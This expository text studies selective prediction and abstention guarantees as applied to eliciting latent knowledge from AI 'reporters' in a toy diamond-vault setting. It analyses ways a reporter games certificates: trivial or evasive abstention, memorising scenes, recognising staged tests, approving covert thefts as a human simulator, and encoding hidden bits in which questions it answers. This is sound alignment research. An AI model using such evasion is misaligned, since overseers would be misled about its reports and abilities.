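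In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the procedure on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that a network must sort into 1,000 categories. They used about 25,000 labelled images to set each threshold and a similar number to test it, with δ = 0.001. In the "top-5" version of the task, a network is right if the true category is among its five best guesses. The results below are for the ResNet-50 network.

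| Target error rate | Top-5 coverage | Top-5 error in the test | Top-1 coverage | Top-1 error in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 59.4% | 1.9% | 25.9% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 88.5% | 4.6% | 48.8% | 4.7% |
| 10% | – | – | 65.0% | 9.9% |

Coverage depends heavily on which score the builder uses. On the top-1 task with another network, VGG-16, using the highest output probability as the score gave about 10% error at 60% coverage. Using a score based on how much the output varied when random neurons were switched off gave more than 20% error at the same coverage.

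### Learn-then-Test

Learn-then-Test, a method by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, certifies thresholds with hypothesis tests. For each threshold on a list, the builder uses labelled data to test the hypothesis that the selective risk exceeds the target. The builder may use any threshold for which they can reject this hypothesis after correcting for the number of tests. One such test is to check whether a binomial upper bound on the selective risk is below the target.

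Fixing the order of the tests removes the need to divide δ. The builder starts with the strictest threshold, moves down the list, and stops at the first failure. The builder can end up with an unsafe threshold only by wrongly passing the first unsafe one on the list, which happens with probability at most δ. But the strictest threshold must let through enough answers to pass its own test. For a 1% error target at 95% confidence, it needs at least 299 answers, all of them right.

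Two papers from 2026 give guarantees of this high-probability type for language models. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* computes an upper confidence bound on the error rate at each threshold and picks the most permissive threshold whose bound meets the target. It works with any uncertainty score.

In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026), a model can replace an uncertain claim in a long text with a vaguer one instead of dropping it. The threshold keeps the risk below α + ε with confidence 1 − δ, and across 500 runs per data set the measured risk was consistently close to the target. A reporter could likewise say that the diamond is gone without saying who took it.

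### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control promises something weaker, that the expected loss on the next question is at most α. It needs a loss between 0 and 1 that can only fall as the threshold rises. One such loss is 1 if the reporter gives a wrong answer and 0 if it answers correctly or abstains. With *n* labelled questions, the builder picks the lowest threshold at which

(number of wrong answers + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ α.

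With 999 questions and α = 1%, this allows nine wrong answers. It works because adding the next question makes a sample of 1,000 with at most ten errors, even if the reporter gets the new question wrong. The threshold is therefore at least as strict as the lowest one that allows at most ten errors on all 1,000. The new question is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so its chance of being one of those errors is at most 1%.

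This result limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, not as a share of the answers given, which is the selective risk. Selective risk does not always fall as the threshold rises, as the ten answers show. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) gives a guarantee for this case. It assigns a loss of 1 − α to a wrong answer, −α to a right one and 0 to ⊥, so the average loss is at most zero exactly when the selective risk is at most α. Dividing these losses by −α gives Chow's scores with *t* = 1 − α, so a selective risk of at most 10% is the same as an average score of at least zero at *t* = 0.9.

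The remaining difficulty is that a single question can move the threshold a long way. With a target of 15%, the simple method gives seven of the ten answers in the table. Without the seventh question, it would give only three. Angelopoulos defines *K* as the largest number of places the threshold can move when one question is removed, and proves that the selective risk is at most

α + 2 max(α, 1 − α) · E[*K*]/(*n* + 1).

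With 999 labelled questions, α = 10% and an average *K* of 5, the guarantee is 10.9%. *K* is usually small if the score orders answers well, and large if the running error rate stays close to α over many answers. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this approach with altering the loss so that it falls steadily, and with accepting a looser bound that covers a whole grid of thresholds.

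Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, show that meeting the condition on a sample does not guarantee the target. They analyse an earlier method, Linear Expectation Constraints, which picks the most permissive threshold at which the total charge on the labelled sample is at most −1. They construct a distribution with four levels of confidence and calculate the method's exact selective risk with 25 labelled questions and a target of 20%. The risk is 20.8%, slightly above the target.

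Wang and colleagues repair the method by starting from a safe threshold, the *anchor*, which they certify on a separate labelled sample. The anchor's margin is its coverage times how far its selective risk falls below the target. If the reporter answers 60% of questions at the anchor, with a selective risk of 6.7% and a target of 20%, the margin is 0.6 × (0.2 − 0.067) = 0.08.

The builder may then lower the threshold past at most *h* more of the *n* calibration questions. A new question falls in this extension with probability at most *h*/(*n* + 1), and the penalty for answering it wrongly is at most 0.8. With 999 calibration questions, a margin of 0.08 therefore allows an extension of about 100 questions, since 0.8 × 100/1000 = 0.08.

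The table shows results for Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight language model, with a target of 20%. Each cell gives the share of questions answered and the error rate among those answers.

| Data set | Earlier method | Anchor only | Anchor with extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 100.0%, 16.0% wrong | 67.3%, 5.4% wrong | 77.5%, 7.8% wrong |
| ARC-Challenge | 99.9%, 4.7% wrong | 93.3%, 2.6% wrong | 99.9%, 4.7% wrong |
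| TriviaQA | 63.8%, 20.2% wrong | 37.2%, 9.9% wrong | 39.0%, 10.4% wrong |

On CommonsenseQA, much of the lost coverage comes from choosing the anchor with the largest margin. Choosing the certified anchor with the highest coverage instead raises coverage to 99.97% of questions, with an error rate of 16.0%. On TriviaQA, small margins limit the extension. With a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, the certified method answers only 0.4% of TriviaQA questions.

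Learn-then-Test answered more questions than the extended anchor in 51 of 60 comparisons, and its guarantee is more useful to someone who will deploy a single reporter. Conformal risk control's guarantee is about the average risk over all the labelled samples the builder might have drawn. Suppose 19 samples in 20 lead to a reporter with a selective risk of 0.5%, and the twentieth leads to one with a risk of 10%. If all these reporters have the same coverage, the average is 0.975%, which meets a target of 1%. Learn-then-Test with δ = 1% would not allow this, because 5% of samples lead to a reporter that misses the target.

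### What an average error rate leaves unprotected

Even a guarantee about one particular reporter covers only its average error across questions. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 questions concern covert thefts. A human simulator that gets only those wrong can pass certification at a target slightly above 1% and still approve every covert theft.

An average also lets safe answers offset risky ones. Suppose 90 answers are certain to be right and ten are certain to be wrong. At *t* = 0.9, the 90 right answers gain 90 points and the ten wrong ones lose 90. Giving all 100 meets a 10% error target exactly, but Chow's rule would give only the 90 right answers. Wang and colleagues observed a milder case on CommonsenseQA. With Qwen2.5-32B, extending the threshold beyond the anchor added 10.28 answers per 100 questions, and 23.4% of these were wrong. The overall error rate stayed far below the 20% target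 because the anchor's answers were so accurate.

A guarantee for every individual question would solve both problems, but no useful method can provide one without further assumptions. *Selective prediction-set models with coverage rate guarantees* cites proofs of this limit for numerical answers. A method whose intervals must contain the truth with a chosen probability at every input, whatever the distribution, has to output infinitely long intervals almost everywhere. A question that occurs only once has only one label, and one label cannot show whether the chance of error was 1% or 50%.

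*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) develops guarantees for groups of questions, but each group needs its own labels. To certify an error rate below 1% on questions about covert thefts, a builder needs about 300 answers to such questions, all correct. If these questions make up 1% of the total, a random sample would need about 30,000 questions to contain 300 of them. Someone would also have to recognise the thefts.

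The certificate also does not cover which questions the reporter declines. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), Rabanser's doctoral thesis, describes how a lender could lower a model's confidence for applicants it wants to avoid, while keeping the model's predictions accurate. The model would then abstain on those applicants, and an accuracy test would not reveal the problem. An auditor can detect this with labelled examples from the affected group, because the model is right much more often than its confidence indicates. A reporter could similarly abstain on every question about one camera and keep its certificate.

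### The gap to an ideal ordering

A builder can use certification to find how far down the list of answers the reporter can safely go, but how many answers it can give depends on how the score orders them. An ideal score would put every right answer ahead of every wrong one. If a classifier is right on a share *a* of all questions, its selective accuracy with this ordering is 100% up to coverage *a*, and *a*/*c* at any higher coverage *c*.

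*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) calls the shortfall from this ideal the *selective-classification gap*. Seven of the ten answers are correct. At 40% coverage, the ideal accuracy is 100% and the actual accuracy is 75%, so the gap is 25 percentage points. At 80% coverage, the ideal is 87.5% and the gap is 12.5 points. The ideal ordering would reduce the area under the risk–coverage curve from 0.153 to 0.065, so the area of the gap is 0.088.

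Rabanser and Papernot bound the gap by a sum of five terms.

| Term | What it measures | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes noise | Uncertainty that remains even for the best possible classifier | Repeated labels, if the labels are the source of the noise |
| Approximation error | How far the classifier falls short of the best possible one | A larger or better-trained model |
| Ranking error | Accuracy lost by answering the wrong questions at a given coverage | A score that orders answers better |
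| Statistical noise | Random variation in a finite test sample | More labelled data |
| Optimisation and shift | Incomplete training, and test data that differ from the training data | Better training, and methods that adapt to new data |

Bayes noise can produce a large gap even with no ranking error. If every answer has the same 70% chance of being right, no score can separate the right answers from the wrong ones, and the gap is 30 points at any coverage up to 70%.

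The formula for approximation error should compare the chance that the classifier is right with the chance that the more likely label is right. The formula as written uses the chance that the label is "yes" instead. If "yes" has a 10% chance of being right everywhere and the classifier always says "yes", the difference is zero and the bound fails. With the correction, Bayes noise and approximation error add up to the whole selective risk, which is never smaller than the gap. The sum is therefore useful as a list of causes but not as a tight estimate.

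Experiments on image data sets support the list. The gap was smaller for larger networks. It was wider for images whose labels people disagreed about, and for test images that the researchers had corrupted or taken from a different hospital.

Rabanser and Papernot compared two sizes of the language model Gemma 3 on two multiple-choice tests, using the probability of the first answer token as the score. The last column of the table gives the gap area for a random ordering. Its accuracy is the same value *a* at every coverage, so the area between its curve and the ideal curve is −*a* ln *a*.

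| Model and test | Accuracy | Gap area | Gap area for a random ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, ARC-Challenge | 56.2% | 0.114 | 0.324 |
| 12B, ARC-Challenge | 68.9% | 0.091 | 0.257 |
| 4B, MMLU | 59.6% | 0.107 | 0.308 |
| 12B, MMLU | 74.5% | 0.082 | 0.219 |

The larger model has a smaller gap on both tests, which the paper attributes to its greater capacity. But in all four rows, the gap is 35% to 37% of what a random ordering would give. The larger model makes fewer errors, but its score is no better at identifying them.

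The 4B model's gap area was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of MMLU questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. A random ordering gives an area of at most 1/*e*, or 0.368, at any accuracy, so the score was little better than chance on the noisiest questions.

### Why recalibration does not improve the ordering

People often recalibrate unreliable confidence scores so that answers with a score of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. Recalibration usually applies an increasing function to every score, which leaves their order unchanged, so at any given coverage the reporter answers the same questions and makes the same errors. For example, squaring the ten scores in the table would change the first column but none of the coverages or risks. A certified threshold would change along with the scores, and the reporter would still give the same answers.

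Recalibration helps a builder who uses Chow's rule, because that rule compares the score with a fixed number. If recalibration lowers an overconfident reporter's scores from 0.95 to 0.8, the reporter will correctly abstain at *t* = 0.9. This moves the reporter to a better point on its risk–coverage curve without changing the curve.

*Temperature scaling*, the most widely used method, is a partial exception. It divides a network's raw outputs by a constant *T* before converting them to probabilities. With three or more possible answers, this can occasionally reverse the order of two questions ranked by top probability. In Rabanser and Papernot's example, one question has raw outputs of −2, −3 and −3, and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. At *T* = 1 the top probabilities are 0.576 and 0.512, and at *T* = 3 they are 0.411 and 0.428. With only two possible answers, such as "yes" and "no", the top probability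 depends only on the difference between the two outputs, so temperature scaling cannot change the order.

Methods that put scores into a few bins can make the ordering worse, because they create ties. Asking an activation oracle the same question twenty times and counting how often the most common answer appears can also create ties, since the count can take at most twenty values.

In tests on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, temperature scaling made confidence more accurate but left the gap almost unchanged. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks reduced the gap the most. Replacing the confidence score takes less computation and requires no retraining. *How to fix a broken confidence estimator* (2023) evaluates several replacements, including one that normalises the network's raw outputs, which can change how predictions are ranked by confidence.

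A builder can also test whether a better ordering is available. Rabanser and Papernot trained a small second network to predict, from a classifier's internal features, whether its answer would be wrong. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten categories, the second network added little to the classifier's own confidence. On CIFAR-100 and on photographs of car models, it predicted errors much better than a single network's confidence did, but barely better than the five-network average.

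## Reporters that meet the guarantee by almost never answering

A certificate limits how often a reporter's answers are wrong, so a reporter that always outputs ⊥ meets it by never giving a wrong answer. Zhou warns in the slides that a classifier with no errors can still be very bad and asks students for examples, and always abstaining is the simplest one. Such a reporter blocks every plan when used as a filter, and its user learns nothing. *Trivial abstention* means meeting an accuracy requirement by answering almost nothing.

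A reporter that never answers is easy to notice, but one that correctly answers one kind of question and abstains on all others is harder to rule out, because it is truthful and sometimes informative.

### A reporter that recognises one scene

Suppose a reporter has stored a single scene from the vault, in which the door is shut, nobody has come in and all 20 sensors read "normal". The diamond is always safe in this scene. The reporter answers "yes" for this scene and outputs ⊥ for every other. This *single-case recogniser* never gives a false answer, but it cannot translate the predictor's variables into plain answers, and it would be just as truthful if the predictor contained no information about thefts.

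The closest published statement of this exploit may be in *Implications of automated ontology identification*, a LessWrong post responding to the Alignment Research Center's work on ELK. The post sets two requirements for a reporter trained on an "easy set" of cases that people can label. The reporter must never answer "yes" when the truth is "no", and it must answer "yes" for at least one case outside the easy set. "No" serves as ⊥ here, so a reporter that always answers "no" meets the first requirement. One of the post's writers explains in the comments that, without the second requirement, a method could memorise the data set and refuse everything else. But a reporter can meet both requirements by recognising just one case outside the easy set.

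The post then argues that if a method could always add one more case, people could add each new case to the training data and repeat the process until the reporter answered everything. Its writers find this implausible and hoped to turn the argument into a proof that no such method exists. A commenter replied with a method that can add cases forever without ever answering all of them. The task is to decide whether a Hungarian essay is about astrology, and the easy set contains simple essays of up to 100,000 characters. If an essay ends in a space, the method deletes the space and runs the previous classifier on the shorter essay. Each round adds essays that are one character longer, provided they end in enough spaces. In the limit, the method deletes all the spaces at the end and runs the original classifier. One of the post's writers agreed, and suggested requiring a reporter to solve some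 percentage of the remaining cases rather than just one more.

The table tests the two reporters against the earlier guarantees, with a confidence of 95% for the certificate.

| Requirement | Always outputs ⊥ | Recognises one scene |
|---|---|---|
| No wrong answers | Passes | Passes |
| At most 3 abstentions on any sequence (KWIK) | Fails | Fails |
| Coverage of at least 99% | Fails | Passes if the scene makes up 99% of questions |
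| Certified selective risk of at most 1% | Fails, having no answers to count | Passes after 299 answers |
| Wrong answers to at most 1% of all questions | Passes | Passes |

The KWIK bound for the toy vault's four rules is three abstentions. The recogniser exceeds it at the fourth scene that differs from its stored one, so the bound excludes the recogniser whenever inputs keep changing. An auditor who watches one run may never see this, because if the stored scene came up a million times in a row, the recogniser would answer every time.

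Coverage depends on how common the stored scene is. If it comes up on one night in 10,000, coverage is 0.01%, and almost any minimum coverage requirement would exclude the reporter. But vaults are usually quiet, and if 995 nights in 1,000 match the stored scene, coverage is 99.5%. This also satisfies Rivest and Sloan's definition of a useful learner with ε = 1%, although the reporter abstains on all five nights when something happens.

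After one correct answer, the certificate's binomial bound still allows an error rate of up to 95%, since a reporter that is wrong 95% of the time has a 5% chance of getting one answer right. After 300 correct answers about the same scene, the certified error rate falls to 1%. This certificate is valid because the reporter never answers any other question. But if the truth about this scene never varies, the 299 answers after the first add no information.

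If the tester had repeated one scene 300 times instead of drawing a random sample, the certificate would be invalid for a reporter that also answered questions about other scenes.

### Memorising, narrowing, padding and evading

A reporter can store its whole training set instead of one scene. If it stores 10,000 scenes from the vault with 20 sensors, and all 1,048,576 patterns of readings are equally common, it will answer slightly under 1% of new questions. A builder who tests it on the training set will see 100% coverage and no errors. If all the sensors read "normal" in half of all scenes, coverage on new questions rises to just over 50%, nearly all of it from that one pattern.

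A less obvious version draws a very narrow boundary around the training data and abstains outside it. Arbital lists narrower boundaries, which it calls "conservatism", as one possible way to notice ambiguous data. In the tank parable, a conservative reporter would say "Soviet" only for Soviet tanks in sunshine and abstain on all those under cloud.

A reporter that answers only when every variable is within set limits can exclude nearly all inputs, even if the limits on each variable are generous. Suppose it requires every number it reads to lie in the middle 90% of that number's usual range, and the numbers vary independently. With 20 numbers, it answers on 0.9²⁰ of inputs, or about 12%. With 4,000 activations, this coverage falls to about 10⁻¹⁸³. Even allowing 99.9% of each range gives a coverage of only 1.8%. Real activations are correlated, so the loss would be smaller, though it could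 still be severe.

Answering only when several reporters agree also reduces the number of questions answered. If five reporters each answer 80% of questions independently, all five answer only 33%. Requiring agreement may not add safety either. In the discussion of the LessWrong post, the writer proposed combining reporters trained on camera, lidar and microphone data to raise a 99% guarantee to 99.9%. A commenter pointed out that different predictors can all make the same errors, in which case the guarantee stays at 99%.

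How narrow the boundary should be depends on the question. The same discussion considers a plan that turns an object into its mirror image, atom by atom. A mirrored diamond is as good as the original, but a mirrored dog would starve, because its body could not use any food on Earth. A reporter that abstained on all mirror images would be safe but would block harmless plans for diamonds. The post argues that a system could not tell the diamond from the dog in this respect without knowing a lot about what people value.

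Coverage is an average over all questions, so it can be high even when a reporter abstains on every hard one. A reporter that abstains on all 100 questions about tampering has zero coverage on them. If its makers add 900 questions about whether the lights are on, and it answers them all, its coverage rises to 90%. Adding easy questions can also lower the error rate. A reporter that answers all 100 tampering questions and gets 20 wrong has an error rate of 20%, but 900 correct answers about the lights bring it down to 2%.

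Something similar can happen without deliberate padding. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that abstaining usually raises average accuracy but can widen the gap between groups. The following example, with invented numbers, shows how.

| | Answers without abstaining | Wrong | Answers with abstaining | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple plans | 900 | 45 (5%) | 800 | 8 (1%) |
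| Complicated plans | 100 | 40 (40%) | 40 | 20 (50%) |
| All plans | 1,000 | 85 (8.5%) | 840 | 28 (3.3%) |

The overall error rate falls by more than half, while the rate for complicated plans rises from 40% to 50%. This happens when the reporter assigns high confidence to many of its wrong answers about complicated plans, so a confidence threshold removes a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones.

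A reporter can also abstain on exactly the questions people need it to answer. Suppose people can judge 900 of 1,000 plans for themselves, and 10 of the other 100 are covert thefts. An evasive reporter answers on the 900 and abstains on the 100. Its coverage is 90% and it makes no errors, but its users learn nothing they could not have worked out themselves.

The cautious reporter from the toy vault does much better on the same plans. If the footage disagrees with the predictor's record of the diamond only in the 10 thefts, this reporter answers 990 questions, including 90 about complicated plans. When it outputs ⊥, we learn that the footage and the record differ, whereas the evasive reporter's ⊥ shows only that the plan is complicated. The two reporters look similar in overall coverage, at 99% for the cautious one and 90% for the evasive one, but on complicated plans their coverage is 90%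 and zero.

### When a coverage floor forces guesses

One remedy is to require a minimum coverage, or *coverage floor*. This excludes a reporter that always abstains, and it excludes the single-case recogniser unless the stored scene is common. But if the floor is higher than the share of questions the reporter has the information to answer, it has to guess on some questions to meet the floor.

In the toy vault, the cautious reporter abstains on the 60 questions in 1,000 where rules 1 and 2 disagree. With a floor of 98%, it must answer 40 of the 60. Each of these answers contradicts one of the two rules, so together they contradict at least one rule 20 or more times. If that rule is the true one, at least 20 answers are wrong. A reporter that always follows one rule risks getting all 40 wrong.

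Zhou's slides include two linear programs from a 2013 paper by Chaudhuri and Zhang. Given the version space and a fixed batch of unlabelled questions, each program maximises the number of answers while keeping the expected number of errors within a set limit, whichever surviving rule is true. With a limit of 1%, or 10 errors in the 1,000 questions, one program divides its guesses between the rules. It can add 10 answers from each, for a coverage of 96%. The other program guesses using only a single chosen rule, so it can add just 10 answers and reaches 95%. Both results apply only to that batch, and an infinite version space can produce infinitely many constraints.

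More generally, let *K* be the share of questions that a reporter can answer correctly, *c* a floor above *K*, and *g* the accuracy of its guesses. A reporter that just meets the floor has a selective risk of

(*c* − *K*)(1 − *g*)/*c*.

If the reporter knows the answers to 60% of questions and the floor is 90%, it must guess on 30% of questions. If half of those guesses are wrong, 16.7% of its answers are wrong. If the floor is below *K*, the reporter can abstain on questions it could have answered. A reporter that knows 90% of the answers and has a floor of 60% can abstain on any third of the questions it knows, including all the important ones. The builder is unlikely to know *K* in advance, since the reporter is meant to find out what the predictor knows.

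A minimum answer rate also has to exclude questions without a definite answer. If 20 questions in 100 are like asking whether a strawberry built from atoms is really a strawberry, a reporter required to answer 90% of all the questions must answer at least 10 of those 20. A commenter on the LessWrong post suggested letting a reporter call such cases ambiguous, since a planner can look for plans in which the diamond is unambiguously safe.

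### A floor for each category

Setting separate coverage minimums for simple and complicated plans would expose the evasive reporter. A builder can measure coverage without knowing the true answers, by counting how often the reporter outputs ⊥, and can therefore enforce a minimum even on plans that nobody can judge.

Such a floor is dangerous for the same reason. Suppose the floor is 80% in each category, and the reporter knows the answers for all 900 simple plans but only 30 of the 100 complicated ones. To reach the floor, it has to guess on 50 of the other 70. If half the guesses are wrong, 25 of its 80 answers about complicated plans are wrong, or 31%. The builder can see that coverage has reached 80% but cannot see the errors. Even if the builder had true labels for every plan, the overall error rate would show up as only 2.6%, because most of the answers are about simple plans.

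A reporter can also meet the floor in each category by recognising only common cases. If there are 50 categories and one scene accounts for 80% of the questions in each, a reporter that stores those 50 scenes meets every floor. Dividing the categories further makes this harder, but leaves fewer questions in each for any measurement.

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* suggests instead making the underlying model equally accurate for all groups before allowing it to abstain. Abstention can then work well. How to train such models without much extra information is still an open problem, as is how to treat groups that receive different coverage.

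### Charging for abstentions or rationing them

Instead of fixing coverage, a builder can charge for each ⊥. Under the scoring rule behind Chow's threshold, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses *t*/(1 − *t*). If ⊥ now costs *c* points instead of nothing, the reporter should answer when its chance *q* of being right satisfies

*q* > *t* − *c*(1 − *t*).

With *t* = 0.9, a 1-point penalty for ⊥ lowers the threshold for answering from 90% to 80%, and a 4-point penalty lowers it to 50%. At 9 points, ⊥ loses as many points as a wrong answer, so the reporter should always answer. The penalty therefore changes decisions in the same way as a lower *t*, without adding to what the reporter knows.

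A useful reporter often scores higher than one that almost never answers, even without a penalty for abstaining. Over 1,000 questions, a recogniser that answers once scores 1 point, while a reporter that answers everything with 95% accuracy scores 500. The penalty changes the outcome when the best available reporter is less reliable. A reporter that is right 85% of the time on every question loses half a point per answer on average, so it should abstain when ⊥ scores zero. If ⊥ loses a point, the reporter should answer everything, and 15% of its answers will be wrong.

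A limit on the number of abstentions resembles a KWIK bound, but without KWIK's inspections the reporter learns nothing from abstaining. Suppose it may abstain 20 times in 1,000 questions, and rules 1 and 2 disagree on 60 of them. With inspections, it needs only one abstention to learn which rule is true. Without them, it uses up its abstentions on the first 20 disputed questions and has to guess on the other 40. A recogniser whose scene comes up on 995 nights in 1,000, however, needs only five abstentions, well within the limit.

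### Test questions with known answers

Floors, charges and limits all count abstentions, whether or not the reporter could have answered. A builder can check directly whether it could have by creating situations where the builder knows the truth. For example, if the builder stages 100 covert thefts, the single-case recogniser abstains on all of them.

Friedl and colleagues describe a weather reporter that would be easy to test this way. It answers questions using one station's measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. If the wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind", which developers could also cause on purpose, they can check the reporter's answers against a second station. A reporter that repeats the faulty reading will lose points, while a capable one will rely on the other measurements or on how windy it usually is.

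But the builder may know an answer that the predictor does not represent. If temperature and rainfall carry no information about the wind, ⊥ is a sensible answer, and penalising it rewards guessing. A good test question needs an answer that the builder knows and the predictor represents. A staged theft is a good candidate if the predictor correctly forecasts the false footage.

The reporter may also learn to recognise the tests. If every staged theft uses the same dummy diamond, a reporter that recognises the dummy can answer 300 questions about staged thefts correctly, receive a certificate of 1% for them, and abstain on every real theft. Varying the staging makes this harder, but the builder still knows the truth only for staged scenes.

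In the formal model that Friedl and colleagues use to describe this limit, the training objective can depend only on variables that the developers observe. A new instrument can add to these variables. When Johann Galle first saw Neptune through a telescope in 1846, he corrected its calculated position by a degree. Astronomers could then have graded answers about Neptune, but not about planets that nobody had yet seen. Staged tests also add to what people can check, but they grade only behaviour, so the impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues still applies.

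### Checking for the expected predictor

The ELK report contains a close relative of the single-case recogniser. The report considers penalising a reporter that works with many different predictors. A direct translator depends on the details of one predictor. For example, it might check for a diamond in the room by testing whether the 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would produce gibberish with a predictor that used those variables for something else. A human simulator works with any predictor that represents the actions and the footage in the same way. A penalty that grows with the number of compatible predictors should therefore favour the translator.

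Their counterexample is a reporter that memorises what its predictor should look like. It answers as a human simulator would if the predictor matches, and gives nonsensical answers otherwise. It works with exactly one predictor, so it receives the lowest possible penalty. Memorising the predictor takes extra parameters, but not many if the predictor has a short description. A model of low-level physics, for example, can have a short description even though it tracks a huge number of atoms, because they all obey the same few laws.

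Both reporters check for something they have stored and produce filler when the check fails. The single-case recogniser is correct when its check succeeds. The reporter in the ELK report recognises the only predictor it will ever be used with, but still reports that the diamond is safe after a covert theft.

Allowing abstention would make this second reporter harder to catch. It would still work with only one predictor, but it could output ⊥ instead of nonsense for unfamiliar ones. An auditor would have little reason to object, because abstaining is a reasonable response to an unfamiliar predictor.

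The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses two proposals to repair the penalty by also penalising any reporter that could easily be turned into one that works with many predictors. This would catch a human simulator with a simple check added, since the check is easy to delete. But a reporter's code can be so scrambled that removing the check is as hard as training a new human simulator from scratch, and the scrambled version may still be simpler than a direct translator.

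Other entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state, which would also count against a reporter that always outputs ⊥. The Alignment Research Center replied that a human simulator can earn this reward by using the predictor's state as a random seed to pick one of the possible worlds that fit the footage, and then describing that world.

Some proposals therefore rewarded only information that helps a second AI system with a task, such as guessing the predictor's activations. A reporter can pass this information in code, for example through its choice of words. Restricting answers to "yes" and "no" removes that channel, but letting the reporter abstain creates another. A reporter that knows the answers to 60 easy questions can send 60 bits by choosing which of them to answer, and every answer it gives will be true.

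## Questions whose true answers nobody can supply

A learner that answers only when all surviving rules agree doesn't need a label for the question it is answering. This makes it attractive for questions about covert thefts, which people cannot label. *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (2016) applied this principle in a system that learns to turn sentences into formal meanings. A *version-space reporter* applies it to the vault, and its class of rules includes both the direct translator and the human simulator.

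### Answering only when translator and simulator agree

Suppose people have labelled many scenes correctly, and only the direct translator and the human simulator fit all the labels. The two reporters answer "Is the diamond in the room?" as follows.

| Scene | Direct translator | Human simulator | Version-space reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robbery in plain view | No | No | No |
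| Covert theft, and the camera still shows the diamond | No | Yes | ⊥ |
| Diamond safe, but a camera fault makes the pedestal look empty | Yes | No | ⊥ |
| Covert tampering with the camera, but nobody takes the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Theft that the predictor fails to represent | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |

The reporter never reports that the diamond is safe when the predictor represents a theft. A drawback is that it also abstains on the camera fault, which is harmless. In the fifth scene "yes" is true, but the owner would still want to hear about the tampering. If a second question were "Does the camera show what is happening in the room?", the translator would answer "no" and the simulator "yes", so the reporter would abstain. In the last scene the reporter is wrong, because it can only pass on what the predictor represents.

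When only the translator and the simulator remain, ⊥ reveals the translator's answer. An owner who watches the footage knows the simulator's answer, so if that is "yes" and the reporter outputs ⊥, the translator's answer must be "no". When more rules survive, ⊥ is weaker evidence of a theft. If 10 scenes in 1,000 are covert thefts and stray rules cause another 90 abstentions, only one abstention in ten indicates a theft, but the owner has 100 scenes to investigate instead of 1,000.

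### When a person answers after ⊥

In the KWIK protocol, the learner sees the true answer after each ⊥. Suppose the toy vault's reporter abstains on a covert theft, and the owner checks the footage, sees the diamond and answers "yes". This label eliminates rule 1, the translator. Only rule 2 remains, so the reporter confidently says "safe" at every later covert theft. It never abstains again, so it never receives a label that could correct it. Its record looks excellent because it abstained only once and people dispute none of its answers.

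An ordinary labeling mistake can do similar damage. If someone wrongly labels scene 3 "yes", that label eliminates rules 1 and 2. Scene 2 has already eliminated rule 4, so only rule 3 remains, and the reporter answers that the diamond is safe whenever the door is shut.

If each label is wrong with probability *e*, the translator survives *m* labels with probability (1 − *e*)^*m*. Christiano and colleagues discuss collecting a billion labels without a single error, and think an error rate of about one in a billion may be achievable with enough care. At that rate, the translator would survive a billion labels with probability 37%. To reduce errors, they suggest that people label only scenes they are confident about, that an AI critic point out how those people might be wrong, and that the builder recheck the few labels that most affect the reporter's answers in disputed scenes. They consider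 label errors less fundamental than the problem that remains with perfect labels, and argue that a learner with a built-in preference for the translator would tolerate a few errors. A version-space learner has no such preference.

The owner can also reply "I'm not sure". This reply rules out no hypotheses, so the translator remains a candidate, but the reporter then abstains on covert thefts forever, and there is no KWIK bound on the number of abstentions.

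### Tolerating a few wrong labels

A more tolerant learner keeps every rule that fits nearly all the labels. This works if the errors are random, but people who are fooled by tampering make errors that the simulator reproduces exactly. If they are fooled in 5% of the training scenes, the simulator has a training error of zero and the translator has one of 5%. For a class as simple as the cutoffs, El-Yaniv and Wiener's margin at 10,000 examples is 22.6 percentage points, so the learner keeps the translator. At a million examples the margin is 2.6 points, so the learner discards the translator, and the additional labels have made the reporter less truthful.

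*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) uses probabilities instead of elimination. An imitator assigns a weight to each model of a demonstrator, considers only the models with enough weight, and asks the demonstrator when it is uncertain. A theorem shows that, with high probability, the true model always stays among those it considers. If the demonstrator is a person labelling footage, this guarantee applies to the human simulator, because that is the true model of the person.

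A few labels from fooled people can eliminate the translator. If both models start with equal weight and allow a 1% chance that a person's label is a slip, each label from a fooled person divides the translator's weight, relative to the simulator's, by 99. At the threshold of 10⁻¹⁴ that the paper uses in an illustration, the translator drops out after the eighth such label.

Balsubramani describes another relaxation, in which hypotheses with fewer training errors get more weight and the learner answers if an overwhelming majority of the weight agrees. This makes the learner more robust to noise, but a single hypothesis can no longer block an answer. If the translator has 1% of the weight and all the other hypotheses vote "safe", the reporter can answer "safe" even though the translator disagrees.

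### Looking for a better source of labels

Giving people more evidence rules out some untruthful reporters, but not all of them. A builder could install extra cameras and microphones, leave them out of what the predictor has to forecast, and show their readings to the people who label the scenes. The new labels would rule out a reporter that simulates a person who sees only the original sensors. But Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* argues that a reporter could then simulate a person who has seen the readings from all the sensors. That reporter would be wrong only when the tampering fools every sensor.

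An experiment after the event doesn't always settle the question either, because the AI system might have tampered with the equipment needed for it. In an extreme case, tiny machines replace every object in the room with a fake that passes almost any test. Even a fake egg produces a yolk when someone cracks it.

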